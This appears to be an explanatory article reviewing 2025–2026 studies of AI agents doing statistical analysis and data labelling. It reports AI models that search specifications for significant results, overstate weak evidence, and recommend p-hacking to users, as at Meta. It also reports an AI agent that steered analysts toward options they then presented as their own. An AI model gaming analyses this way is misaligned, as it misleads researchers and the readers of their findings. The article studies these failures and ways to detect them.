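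Some models changed their stated preference by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question Opus had written it to address, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests miss. Both researchers and models were instructed not to focus on this when scoring. When both proposals addressed the same question, though, the models' explanations suggest that how well the proposals answered it drove 42% of their choices. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

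Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs that addressed different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the pairs that addressed the same question. There were just 18 of those, so an improvement of 17 points is about three pairs. But if the pattern is general, a model asked to choose between two study plans may prefer the one that better fits the user's request, even when the other is the better study. Such a model would be a poor check on a plan that already leans toward the result the user wants.

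A plan's polish is also a poor guide to its chance of success. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals from six models with papers that researchers in the same fields later published. Experts who did not know which were which rated the models' proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success.

Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, after expert teams had used it in biology exercises. According to the assessment, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A researcher who hopes her idea is original would probably welcome that overestimate.

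Models may plan research better when they can measure success. In an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), AI agents devised ways of training other models to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods significantly reduced these faults. The agents had benchmarks that showed whether a method worked. The teacher planning a tutoring study has no such benchmark for her design, because the true effect of tutoring is what she is trying to find out.

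## Choosing the test when a significant result is wanted

Even a good plan usually leaves some choices open until the data arrive. Once the tutoring scores are in, an assistant still has to decide which test to run, whether to adjust for last year's marks, what to do about the five absentees and whether to report boys and girls separately. It also has to choose a functional form, the shape of the relationship it assumes. For example, it could assume that tutoring adds the same number of points to every pupil's score, or the same percentage. It must also choose how to calculate the standard error, which can change whether a result is significant without changing the estimate.

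Suppose ten tutors each taught ten of the 100 tutored pupils. The standard error of 1.4 points assumes that pupils' scores are independent, but pupils who share a tutor may do well or badly together. If their scores have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises to √(1.9 + 1), or about 1.7 points. The estimate is still 3 points, but the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.08. The smaller standard error suits a school that wants to know about these ten tutors, and the larger one suits a school interested in tutoring in general. An assistant told to find a significant effect could use the smaller one and give a good reason for it.

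### Asking openly for significance

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, tested how Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex handle this kind of freedom. They had the coding agents analyse data from four published studies with null results, each with a different research design. They used two framings of the task and four levels of instruction, and ran ten sessions for each combination of agent, study, framing and instruction level, 640 in total.

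The agents' estimates held steady under ordinary requests. When the instructions openly asked for a significant result, the agents refused and described the request as misconduct. This is a demanding test because the studies had null results, and an analyst who wants significance from such data can usually get it only by searching through different analyses. But the studies were already published, so their results may have been in the models' training data, which could also have kept the estimates steady.

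When Asher and colleagues presented the request differently, the agents stopped refusing and searched through specifications for a significant result. They had therefore been able to p-hack all along, and had refused because they recognised the request as improper.

Two later experiments put similar pressure on the same two products, Claude Code and Codex, and it affected their numerical results less. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, an instruction to favour the hypothesis raised the share of significantly negative estimates from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex. The confidence intervals overlapped, but the instruction did change Claude Code's verdicts. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether the agents could reproduce published results, using prompts meant to make them search for the wanted result. Codex became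 more accurate, largely because the share of tasks on which its code failed to run fell from 17.8% to 0.5%. The pressure seems to have made it more persistent. This is weak evidence of integrity, though, because an agent that searched for the published number would also score well on this test.

### Why a randomised trial leaves less room

When the agents did search, they had less room to inflate the estimate in the randomised trial than in the observational studies, where the researchers had not assigned the treatment at random. Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. Adding a control variable to a comparison of two groups changes the estimate by

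b × d,

where d is the difference between the groups' averages on that variable, and b is how much the outcome changes with each unit of it among pupils in the same group.

In the tutoring trial, last year's marks differ between the groups only by chance. If those marks also have a standard deviation of 10, the typical gap with 100 pupils in each group is about 1.4 marks. If each extra mark predicts 0.7 more points on the new test, controlling for last year's marks will typically move the estimate by about 1 point, which is enough to matter in a small study. With 1,000 pupils in each group, the typical change would be only 0.3 points.

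Now suppose the school had tutored volunteers, whose marks were already 4 points higher. Adding the same control would lower the estimate by 2.8 points, however many pupils took part. An observational dataset may contain dozens of such variables, some that raise the estimate and some that lower it, and analysts can reasonably disagree about which to include. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but these shifts do not. An analyst can therefore find significant results in both directions in a very large observational study.

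Observational designs also require their own choices. An analyst comparing pupils just above and just below a pass mark has to decide how close to the mark pupils must be to be included. In a difference-in-differences study, the analyst has to choose a comparison group and a period. A trial, by contrast, has an obvious default, the simple difference between the groups as randomised, so a reader can at least ask why the analyst departed from it.

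Random assignment still leaves the analyst to choose which outcome and subgroup to report, so a trial limits the search for a significant result only if the question also names the outcome and the group of people. The simulated employment trials that Gunsilius and colleagues used had nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. If these 18 measurements were unrelated, testing each one once would give a 60% chance of at least one false positive, before the analyst looked at any subgroup. Gunsilius and colleagues also took data from three real randomised experiments, on workplace wellness, mothers' employment and ethical shopping, and gave participants a treatment label that could not have any effect. When they asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding, it reported a significant one on 97% of the 102 datasets.

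Rerunning the model on random subsets of the data shows how strongly the results drove its choice of analysis. In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again on about 10% of the subsets where that analysis looked at least as significant as it had at first, and on only 0.3% of the others. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a real effect on employment, the model usually found it. It picked an outcome with no true effect on 12 of 99 datasets when the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, and on one of 99 when the increase was 9.6 points. Asking for a striking result is therefore most dangerous when the true effect is small or absent.

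### AI analysts told to find support

Bertran and colleagues instead instructed AI analysts to favour a hypothesis to varying degrees. They used three datasets. One was the red-card data, and another came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third came from American election surveys, which they used to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

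The analysts ran on four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3), and each analyst received one of five personas. One was neutral. Two described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible without asking for a particular result. A fourth told the analyst to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged exploration that amounts to p-hacking.

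Across the three datasets, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the fifth persona than under the sceptical one. The sceptical and hopeful personas, which only held an expectation, differed much less from each other. In the red-card data and the programming trial, the two personas that sought confirmation also produced smaller p-values, while the sceptical and hopeful ones produced about the same p-values as the neutral one. In the election data, all five personas produced widely scattered p-values.

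The 66-point gap came from the programming trial. This need not contradict the finding that trials leave less room, because Bertran and colleagues counted verdicts, while the other experiment measured inflation in estimates. When an effect is close to the threshold, a small change in the estimate or its standard error can turn "not supported" into "supported". Bertran and colleagues suggest that the gaps differ because the underlying effects differ in strength. Neither experiment compares the same question with and without random assignment, so the arithmetic above is a better guide to what randomisation does than the contrast between the two experiments.

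An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong estimand or unsuitable methods. Of 4,946 runs, 67% passed. The table shows the percentage the auditor rejected.

| AI analyst's model | Sceptical | Neutral | Hopeful | Seeks support | Encouraged to p-hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
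| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The share of runs excluded rose from 21–23% to 53–57% when the instructions asked for support. According to the auditor's explanations, the confirmation-seeking analysts searched through specifications and overstated their findings far more often than the others. Competence at ordinary analysis did not prevent this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest exclusion rate under the neutral persona but still had nearly half its runs excluded under the strongest confirmation-seeking one.

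Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. Its own runs had the lowest overall exclusion rate, 18%, which may mean that it was the best analyst or that it was lenient toward work resembling its own. With a single auditor, there is no way to tell which. It did reject many of its own confirmation-seeking runs.

Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. An audit of this kind also would not stop a determined user, since 43% to 47% of the confirmation-seeking runs passed. Someone who tried again after each rejection would need a little over two attempts on average to pass.

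Refusal looks less dependable in these results than in the 640 sessions with Claude Code and Codex. The AI analysts searched even when given the fifth persona, which was not subtle. The difference may be because the models were mostly older or weaker, or because a persona comes across as a role to play and a direct request as a proposal to cheat. In either case, refusal depends on the user's choice of model or the wording of the request.

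### Newer models

Gunsilius and colleagues made similar requests to models released in the second half of 2026. In one test, which used the New Jersey fast-food data collected by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, they asked for the most statistically compelling finding. That is close to an open request for significance, and OpenAI's models complied.

GPT-6-Luna reported that the higher minimum wage had added 2.97 employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). A regression in Card and Krueger's original paper gives 2.30 employees (p = 0.055). Both analyses are reasonable, but only GPT-6-Luna's result is significant at the 5% level. GPT-6-Luna left managers out of the employment count and used a different standard error. Card and Krueger counted managers, adjusted for whether the company owned the restaurant, and kept only the 357 restaurants with complete data on employment and wages.

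To see whether significance had influenced the choice, Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model on 3,000 random subsets of 150 restaurants. It picked its original analysis on 12.6% of the subsets where that analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the original one, and on 7.2% of the rest. They express this as a selection multiplier,

λ = P(analysis chosen | its p-value is this low or lower) / P(analysis chosen).

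A λ of 1 means that the choice does not depend on how significant the result is. Here λ was 1.72. It was 1.79 for GPT-6.1-Terra and 1.98 for GPT-6.1-Sol, which are both stronger models, so λ did not fall with greater capability.

Most of the shift in results came from two decisions: how to measure employment and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. GPT-6-Luna chose each option at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result, and in one case 12.6 times as often. But it still used its preferred employment measure, full-time-equivalent staff without managers, 39% of the time when another measure would have given a lower p-value. Its choices therefore reflected both significance and some idea of what was sensible, much as a human analyst's might. Two other models reviewed the analyses and judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound. No single step in selection on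 this scale would give a model grounds to refuse.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, declined to lead with the most compelling result, on the grounds that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence. Its λ was almost exactly 1. It named the original study in 18.7% of its logs, so Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data to check whether it was relying on memory. With the disguised data, λ rose only to 1.01.

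Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not show the same restraint in the simulated employment trials that had no true effect, where it reported a significant result 74% of the time. The request there was milder than in the fast-food test, which may be why Sonnet did not refuse. Even in the fast-food test, Sonnet looked at the data about 30 times before the analysis it reported.

### P-hacking in daily use

Researchers wrote the requests used in experiments like these, but there is also evidence from ordinary work at Meta. Staff there use an AI agent to help with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. The model chooses which procedures to run, and conventional code calculates every number. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, report that in a number of sessions the agent still recommended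 p-hacking to experimenters who wanted positive results, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. They do not say how often this happened.

Some users asked the agent whether there was any seven-day period in which their result was significant. Choosing the days this way biases the result even if the arithmetic is correct. A 28-day test contains four separate weeks, and checking each of them gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Checking all 22 overlapping seven-day periods gives a higher chance. Random assignment does not prevent this.

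Daley and colleagues at Meta now audit completed sessions instead of relying only on the model's refusals. They look for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions added after someone saw the results, and experiments extended because the first result was disappointing.

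## Giving the AI analyst a prior belief

Many researchers who would never ask for a significant result still tell their AI assistant what they think is true. Miao, Pritchard and Zou tested whether that alone can change a finding. They gave AI analysts a dataset, a question and a belief, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. On all four questions, analysts given opposite beliefs reported different and often opposing conclusions.

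### Four questions, two beliefs each

The questions were how immigration affects support for welfare, how coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether gut bacteria are linked to body mass index. All the data were real. The immigration data came from the same international survey that the 73 human teams had used and covered about 152,000 respondents. The two beliefs differed about the direction of the effect for immigration and coffee, and about whether there was any effect for social media and gut bacteria.

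Each AI analyst received its belief through a short persona. One persona described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other described a scientist who wanted the laws relaxed and thought immigration may even strengthen that support. Both personas ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither contained a request for a particular result. Miao and colleagues ran 20 analysts per persona on each question, 160 in all, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

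Every analyst fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, for a total of about $270 across all 160 runs.

On immigration, the analysts had to report how much the probability of supporting government welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two camps' average findings differed by 2 percentage points (0.020). Miao and colleagues calculated a gap of 2.8 percentage points (0.028) among 42 of the human teams.

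The comparison with humans is less direct than it looks. Miao and colleagues counted a human team as anti-immigration if it had said beforehand that it believed the hypothesis, whatever laws it favoured, while Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams by the laws they favoured. Borjas and Breznau found a raw gap of 0.033, which they call small. They report a larger effect after adjusting for discipline, but Auspurg and Brüderl dispute it. The units may also differ, since *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* describes the human estimates as standardised.

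Z-statistics avoid the problem of units, and on that scale the gap between the two camps was 5.7 for the AI analysts and 0.6 for the humans. A gap of 5.7 is wide enough that typical reports from the two AI camps could both be significant and point in opposite directions, since the thresholds for significance, −1.96 and 1.96, are only 3.9 apart. Part of the difference between the AI analysts and the humans is probably because the human teams contributed 897 estimates, about 21 per team, while each AI analyst contributed only the one it had picked.

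Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year. This broke any real link between immigration and attitudes without changing the attitude data, yet the gap between the camps persisted. A shuffle can leave a chance correlation behind, but both camps had the same shuffled data, so chance in the data can't explain why they disagreed. The camps also disagreed on both real and shuffled data when the researchers replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4.

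### How a belief reaches the estimate

Because Miao and colleagues logged every specification, they could see when the camps separated. Let G₁ be the gap between the camps' average estimates in the first round, G₁₀ the gap in the tenth, and G the gap between the findings they finally reported. Then

G = G₁ + (G₁₀ − G₁) + (G − G₁₀).

The first bracket measures exploration, or how much the camps differ in what they try. The second measures selection, or how much further apart they end up because of which result they choose to report.

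In the first round, analysts with opposite beliefs got about the same estimates on average, so the gap G₁ was close to zero. From the second round on, each analyst could see its earlier results and had to explain what it would change before fitting ten more specifications. The gap widened with each round.

Two of the analysts, one from each camp, read the same negative estimate differently, which could lead them to different but reasonable next steps. An analyst who expects immigration to erode support for welfare might accept the estimate and check that it holds in other countries and years, while one who expects the opposite might suspect a poor measure and try a better one.

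The choice of immigration measure affected the results most. A stock is the share of the population born abroad, and a flow is net migration over a period. Miao and colleagues pooled about 6,000 specifications from the two camps and a third group with no stated belief, and kept the 4,392 that passed a methodological review. With other choices held equal, using a stock cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while using a flow multiplied them by about five. Compared with the anti-immigration analysts, the pro-immigration analysts had 2.2 times the odds of using flows and lower odds of using stocks. For the other choices too, the more positive the results an option tended to give, the more the pro-immigration camp favoured it.

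Both groups of AI analysts obtained some estimates that favored the other group's belief, and the two ranges of estimates overlapped heavily, so analysts had plenty of room to choose which result to report. In both groups, the result an analyst reported fit its assigned belief better than the result of the average specification it had tried.

The bias in each choice can be small. The middle 95% of the reviewed specifications covered a range of 0.040, so their standard deviation would be about 0.010 if they followed a bell curve. Two camps could then end up 0.020 apart if each reported a result one standard deviation from the middle, in opposite directions. Such results would not be outliers, because about one specification in six would be at least that far from the middle on a given side.

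The gap between the camps remained in a version of the experiment that fixed the estimand. Every analyst had to report the effect of the immigrant stock on a composite measure of support for welfare, so none could switch from stocks to flows or pick a convenient survey question. The gap presumably remained because analysts could still choose the countries, years, control variables and type of model.

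### What the reviewers accepted

The AI reviewer that passed 86% of the reports ran on a different model, GPT-5.4 in Codex, so that the analysts' model would not review its own work. But another AI agent had already checked each analysis and, where necessary, fixed how it calculated uncertainty, so the 86% pass rate was measured after any corrections.

In the human review, three people with doctoral-level training in statistics judged each of the 40 sampled analyses, and a majority passed 78% of them. That figure is hard to interpret because agreement between the reviewers was low. Three reviewers who each passed 70% of analyses at random would also produce a majority pass rate of 78% (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The real reviewers did read the analyses, but with such low agreement, a majority vote is weak evidence that any particular analysis is sound.

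The reviewers also judged only whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question. They were instructed not to treat a different choice as a mistake. They saw a summary of the outcome, sample, control variables and method, but not the estimate or the 99 specifications that the analyst had passed over. A reviewer could therefore apply the standard perfectly without learning anything about how the analyst chose among the specifications.

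A finer scale might reveal more. In the human immigration study, participants graded anonymous descriptions of one another's models, also without seeing the results. Borjas and Breznau report that models from moderate teams averaged 0.35 on a standardised scale, against 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. The reviewers seem to have noticed something unusual in designs that might still have met a pass mark. But they may just have preferred conventional models, which, as Borjas and Breznau point out, are not necessarily right.

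### A search that the instructions required

Miao and colleagues made selection unavoidable by requiring each analyst to fit 100 specifications and report one, with no rule for choosing. They also told the analysts to vary seven kinds of choice and pointed out that different control variables can change the sign of an estimate. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing individual analytic choices, notes that this search was more prescribed than the one Bertran and colleagues allowed.

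The belief was also harder to ignore than a passing remark from a user would be, because every round began with an instruction to recall "your perspective on this research question". The pro-immigration persona included no request for a particular result, but it went beyond stating an opinion by describing a scientist who approaches empirical analysis from that perspective and trusts their own judgement about which findings are most credible.

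The required search probably explains much of the size of the gap between the camps. The best evidence is that the gap was near zero in the first round. If the analysts had stopped there and reported the average of their ten estimates, their beliefs would have made almost no difference. The search can't explain why the camps moved in opposite directions, because both had the same quota and the same seven kinds of choice.

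Experiments without a quota mostly agree. Bertran and colleagues had each AI analyst carry out one complete analysis and decide for itself how much to try. For the hopeful persona, they told the analyst that a paper bound for a top journal depended on this last piece of evidence, and that the analyst was already convinced the hypothesis was true. They also told it to be open about how strong the evidence was. Even so, analysts with the hopeful persona reached verdicts that differed only modestly from those of analysts with the sceptical persona.

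AI analysts try multiple specifications even without being told to. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* used the same immigration survey but set no quota. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 specifications per run, though its written plans had implied only about 20, and Codex fitted an average of 18, compared with about 16 for a human team. A quota of 100 is therefore roughly double what Claude Code did unprompted and more than five times what Codex did. But a stated anti-immigration belief did not change either system's average estimates or verdicts in that study, so a long search does not by itself turn a belief into a biased result.

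### Beliefs that nobody assigned

An AI analyst may also bring its own beliefs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) gave four models identical data under different labels, with no persona and no quota. In the medical version, 20,000 simulated health records showed that an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. Yang called the exposure alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others. All four models had already rated alcohol as the more likely cause.

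The right analysis adjusted for patients' characteristics before the exposure and gave an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9. The records also included clinic visits and medication use after the exposure. Adjusting for these is a mistake when measuring the whole effect, and here it made the harm look smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 chose an analysis with this mistake in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs. After first fitting the right specification, it ran an average of 4.5 more commands under the vaccination label and 1.1 under the alcohol label. Continuing after an unwelcome result and stopping after a welcome one is a form of selection, even without a quota.

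Yang used a second dataset to test whether the models had made the mistake because they thought the later variables played a different role for vaccines than for alcohol. In this dataset the exposure was harmless, and the same mistake made it look harmful. If the models had a fixed view about the variables, they should have kept making the mistake mainly for vaccines. Instead, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 made it in 20% of the alcohol runs and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 12%, and neither made it in any vaccine run. Claude Opus 4.8 never made it in this dataset, so the evidence that its analysis follows its beliefs is less complete. GPT-5.6 Sol never made it in either dataset.

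Using prior knowledge is sometimes reasonable. Alcohol is a more likely cause of throat cancer than a vaccine, and an analyst who demands stronger evidence for a surprising claim may be right more often. But a user who wants to know what a particular dataset shows cannot tell how much of the answer came from the model's prior beliefs.

Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between the alcohol and vaccine runs. GLM-5.2 originally concluded that the exposure was harmful in all the alcohol runs but only 12% of the vaccine runs. The vaccine figure rose to 28% when Yang specified that the estimand was the total effect, and to 46% when he also pointed out which variables came after the exposure. The remaining gap was 54 percentage points.

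AI analysts can report false findings even when the prompt states no opinion. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave AI agents simulated financial data in which nothing predicted returns. Under neutral instructions, the agents reported beating the benchmark in 16% to 44% of the samples, compared with 8% for a conventional test corrected for multiple comparisons.

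### What this means for ordinary use

If a teacher mentions that she believes in tutoring and asks for one analysis, her request is closer to the conditions in Bertran and colleagues' study than to those in Miao and colleagues', so her remark will probably shift the estimate little. The risk grows if she looks at each result and asks what else the assistant could try. After a few such exchanges, she has recreated the ten rounds. Her belief is restated each time, she and the assistant can both see which choices support it, and she also chooses when to stop.

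An experiment by Anthropic suggests that she would find it hard to notice when the assistant favours one option and overrule it. According to *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian news report by The Insider, 50 specialists in causal analysis used Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme. They faced four choices, each between two defensible options, such as measuring productivity per hectare or per unit of cost. A hidden coin toss decided which option Claude Code would argue for, and it was not allowed to mislead them.

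The specialists took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. They changed position 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with a view they had already stated. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from the agent. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so an ordinary assistant would probably sway people less. The specialists who worked with the agent also finished faster and made fewer serious errors, so they have good reason to keep trusting it.

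## Using a language model to label the data

The AI analysts described so far worked with existing numbers, but researchers also use language models to produce the numbers. A model labels thousands of essays, news reports, images or survey answers, with labels such as "uncivil" or "supports its argument with evidence", and researchers then analyze the labels as measurements in a statistical test. Errors in the labels can produce an apparent effect where none exists, even if the researcher runs only one test and chose it in advance.

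### How labelling errors create an effect

Suppose a study of a tutoring programme has 1,000 pupils in a tutored group and 1,000 in a comparison group, and each pupil writes one essay. In each group, 400 essays support their argument with evidence, so tutoring made no difference. But the tutors taught their pupils stock phrases such as "the evidence shows", which make a supported argument easier to spot. The model that labels the essays therefore misses 5% of the supported ones in the tutored group and 20% in the comparison group.

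| | Tutored | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly supported | 400 | 400 |
| Supported, but missed by the model | 20 | 80 |
| Labelled as supported | 380 | 320 |

The model labels 95% of the essays correctly, yet its labels show a benefit of 6 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.005. As with the tutoring volunteers, a larger study would only make this false effect look more convincing.

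If an essay's error is its label minus the truth, counting "supported" as 1 and "unsupported" as 0, the bias in the estimated benefit is

average error in the tutored group − average error in the comparison group,

which here is −0.02 − (−0.08), or 0.06. Missing the same share of supported essays in both groups would not create a false effect, but it would shrink a real one. If tutoring raised the true share from 40% to 50% and the model missed a fifth of the supported essays everywhere, the labels would show 32% and 40%.

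A labeller's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much its errors will bias an estimate. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. A labeller that got 15% of the records wrong at random gave an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers that were each about 94% accurate, but missed more cases in one group than in the other, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

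Yang and Wang then had eight models rescore pupils' essays from a real randomised trial of a literacy programme. The original human scores gave an effect size of 0.44, while the models' scores gave between 0.19 and 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human scorers did not give the effect size closest to theirs. In a second study, on whether Russian state television credits officials for good economic news, labels from two of the eight models reversed the sign of the original result. The original labels came from crowdworkers, who may also have been wrong, but the models also disagreed with one another on at least 29% of the news items.

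### How often conclusions go wrong

The largest measurement of this problem comes from Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 labelling tasks in published social science, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels.

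The table gives the error rates for three of the models and for labels assigned at random. The false positive rate covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference. The next two columns cover hypotheses for which they showed a significant difference. The last column gives the average error in the size of effects that the model labels detected with the right sign.

| Source of labels | False positive | Missed effect | Wrong sign | Error in size |
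|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | – |

Larger models missed far fewer real effects, but they produced about as many false positives as the smallest one. All 18 models had false positive rates between 25.7% and 32.7%. Random labels produced few false positives, because random errors do not differ systematically between groups.

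These rates probably overstate the danger for some studies. Baumann and colleagues counted a false positive whenever the model labels gave a significant result and the human labels did not, and these cases were most common when the human p-value was just above 0.05. A second set of human labels would sometimes disagree with the first in such cases too. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, and a model may react to the keyword itself. But error rates were still high for hypotheses with p-values far from 0.05.

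The risk also depended heavily on the task. The overall rate of wrong conclusions was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. A researcher could not have predicted the rate from how well human labellers agreed with one another.

### Choosing the model and the prompt

The rates in the table describe accidental errors, in which a researcher picks a reasonable model and prompt and gets a wrong answer. A researcher who wants a particular answer can try several combinations and keep one that gives it. With the 90 to 126 combinations available for each task, Baumann and colleagues found that at least one gave a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true difference. Among the hypotheses with a true difference, at least one combination hid the effect for 98.1%, and at least one gave a significant result in the wrong direction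 for 68.3%. Using only the seven best models lowered the 94.4% and 98.1% figures to just under 70%.

This is p-hacking that happens before the researcher runs any test on the final labels. She may do it without realising, by asking an assistant to improve the labelling prompt each time the result disappoints her.

Evidence on how much the prompt matters is mixed. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that the model Mistral labelled 37.1% of a set of texts as opposing abortion when the prompt stressed safety, and 53.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. The true figure was 67.5%. But *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment with 100 wordings of one rating task, some in Shakespearean prose, in which the wording barely affected the correlations between measurements. Correlations can be high even when errors differ between groups, as the literacy trial showed. Baumann and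 colleagues found that neither longer prompts nor prompts with examples reduced wrong conclusions much, so no style of prompt seems to make a result safe.

### Newer models

The models that Baumann and colleagues tested are now out of date. Later tests are much smaller, so they don't provide updated error rates, but they show that the problem persists. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) used GPT-5.5, its mini version and three open-weight models to label three sets of political texts.

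One set consisted of American legislators' tweets, which the models labelled as civil or uncivil. According to the human labels, Republicans were slightly less uncivil than Democrats. According to the labels from all ten combinations of model and prompt, Republicans were more uncivil, and eight of these results were statistically significant. In the other two sets, GPT-5.5 came close to the human result on whether newspaper articles conveyed a political threat, and the best models came close on attack advertisements.

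The tweets also show why agreement between models is only weak evidence that their labels are right. When at least one of two models got a tweet wrong, both got it wrong 52% of the time on average. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would expect 13% if the errors were independent. A researcher who checked her result with several models would have found that they all agreed on a wrong result. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had trained on human labels for this task, made different mistakes and came close to the human result.

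Some concepts, such as sentiment, are easier to measure. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared models from seven providers on transcripts of companies' calls with investors. A call's sentiment was positively and significantly related to stock returns whichever provider's model scored it.

### Registering a plan for the next model

Preregistration normally works because the data do not exist when the researcher commits to a plan. When a model does the labelling, the texts and the model are both available before she commits. She can try fifty prompts, find one that gives the result she wants, register that prompt as her plan, and then present the result as confirmation.

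Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that nobody can query yet. Their protocol has four steps:

1. The researcher develops the whole procedure on current models. This covers the prompt, the settings, the rule for handling unusable answers and the statistical test.
2. She registers the procedure along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The rule might name model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score, and it must be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release.
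3. She waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. She runs the registered procedure on that model and reports the result.

For the models that Thomas and colleagues considered, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of only about ten days.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second should be lower about half the time. They tested 20 models from four providers in 11 configurations, which differed in wording, settings and the number of items per prompt. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model attributed at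 least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

Of the 23 such hacks on the reviews, 17 (73.9%) fell below the threshold on the next model with usable answers, as did 32 of the 44 (72.7%) on the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment in March 2026. Of the seven configurations that had succeeded on GPT-5.4, the last model released before that date, six failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

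Most of the diary "hacks" were probably luck, because the threshold of 53% was low. With 100 pairs of diaries, a model that guessed at random would reach it about 31% of the time. A significant result at the usual level requires 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that. About three-quarters of all the diary results fell below 53%, so roughly that share of hacks would have disappeared even if each model's result were unrelated to the previous one's.

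In the diary results, directional framing barely changed the models' average answers. One prompt described the second day as a follow-up day on which healthier choices might show. With that prompt, the 18 models with usable answers picked the second day 50.7% of the time on average, compared with 50.6% with the plain prompt.

A protocol that removes lucky results is still useful, because ordinary p-hacking exploits luck. Thomas and colleagues also found that it detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement with the same model. But it offers less protection against biases that models share. About 12% of all the review results reached the 3% threshold, but 26% of the hacks reached it again on the next model. Four of the six hacks that survived gave the model ten reviews at a time. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some errors carry over from one model to the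 next.

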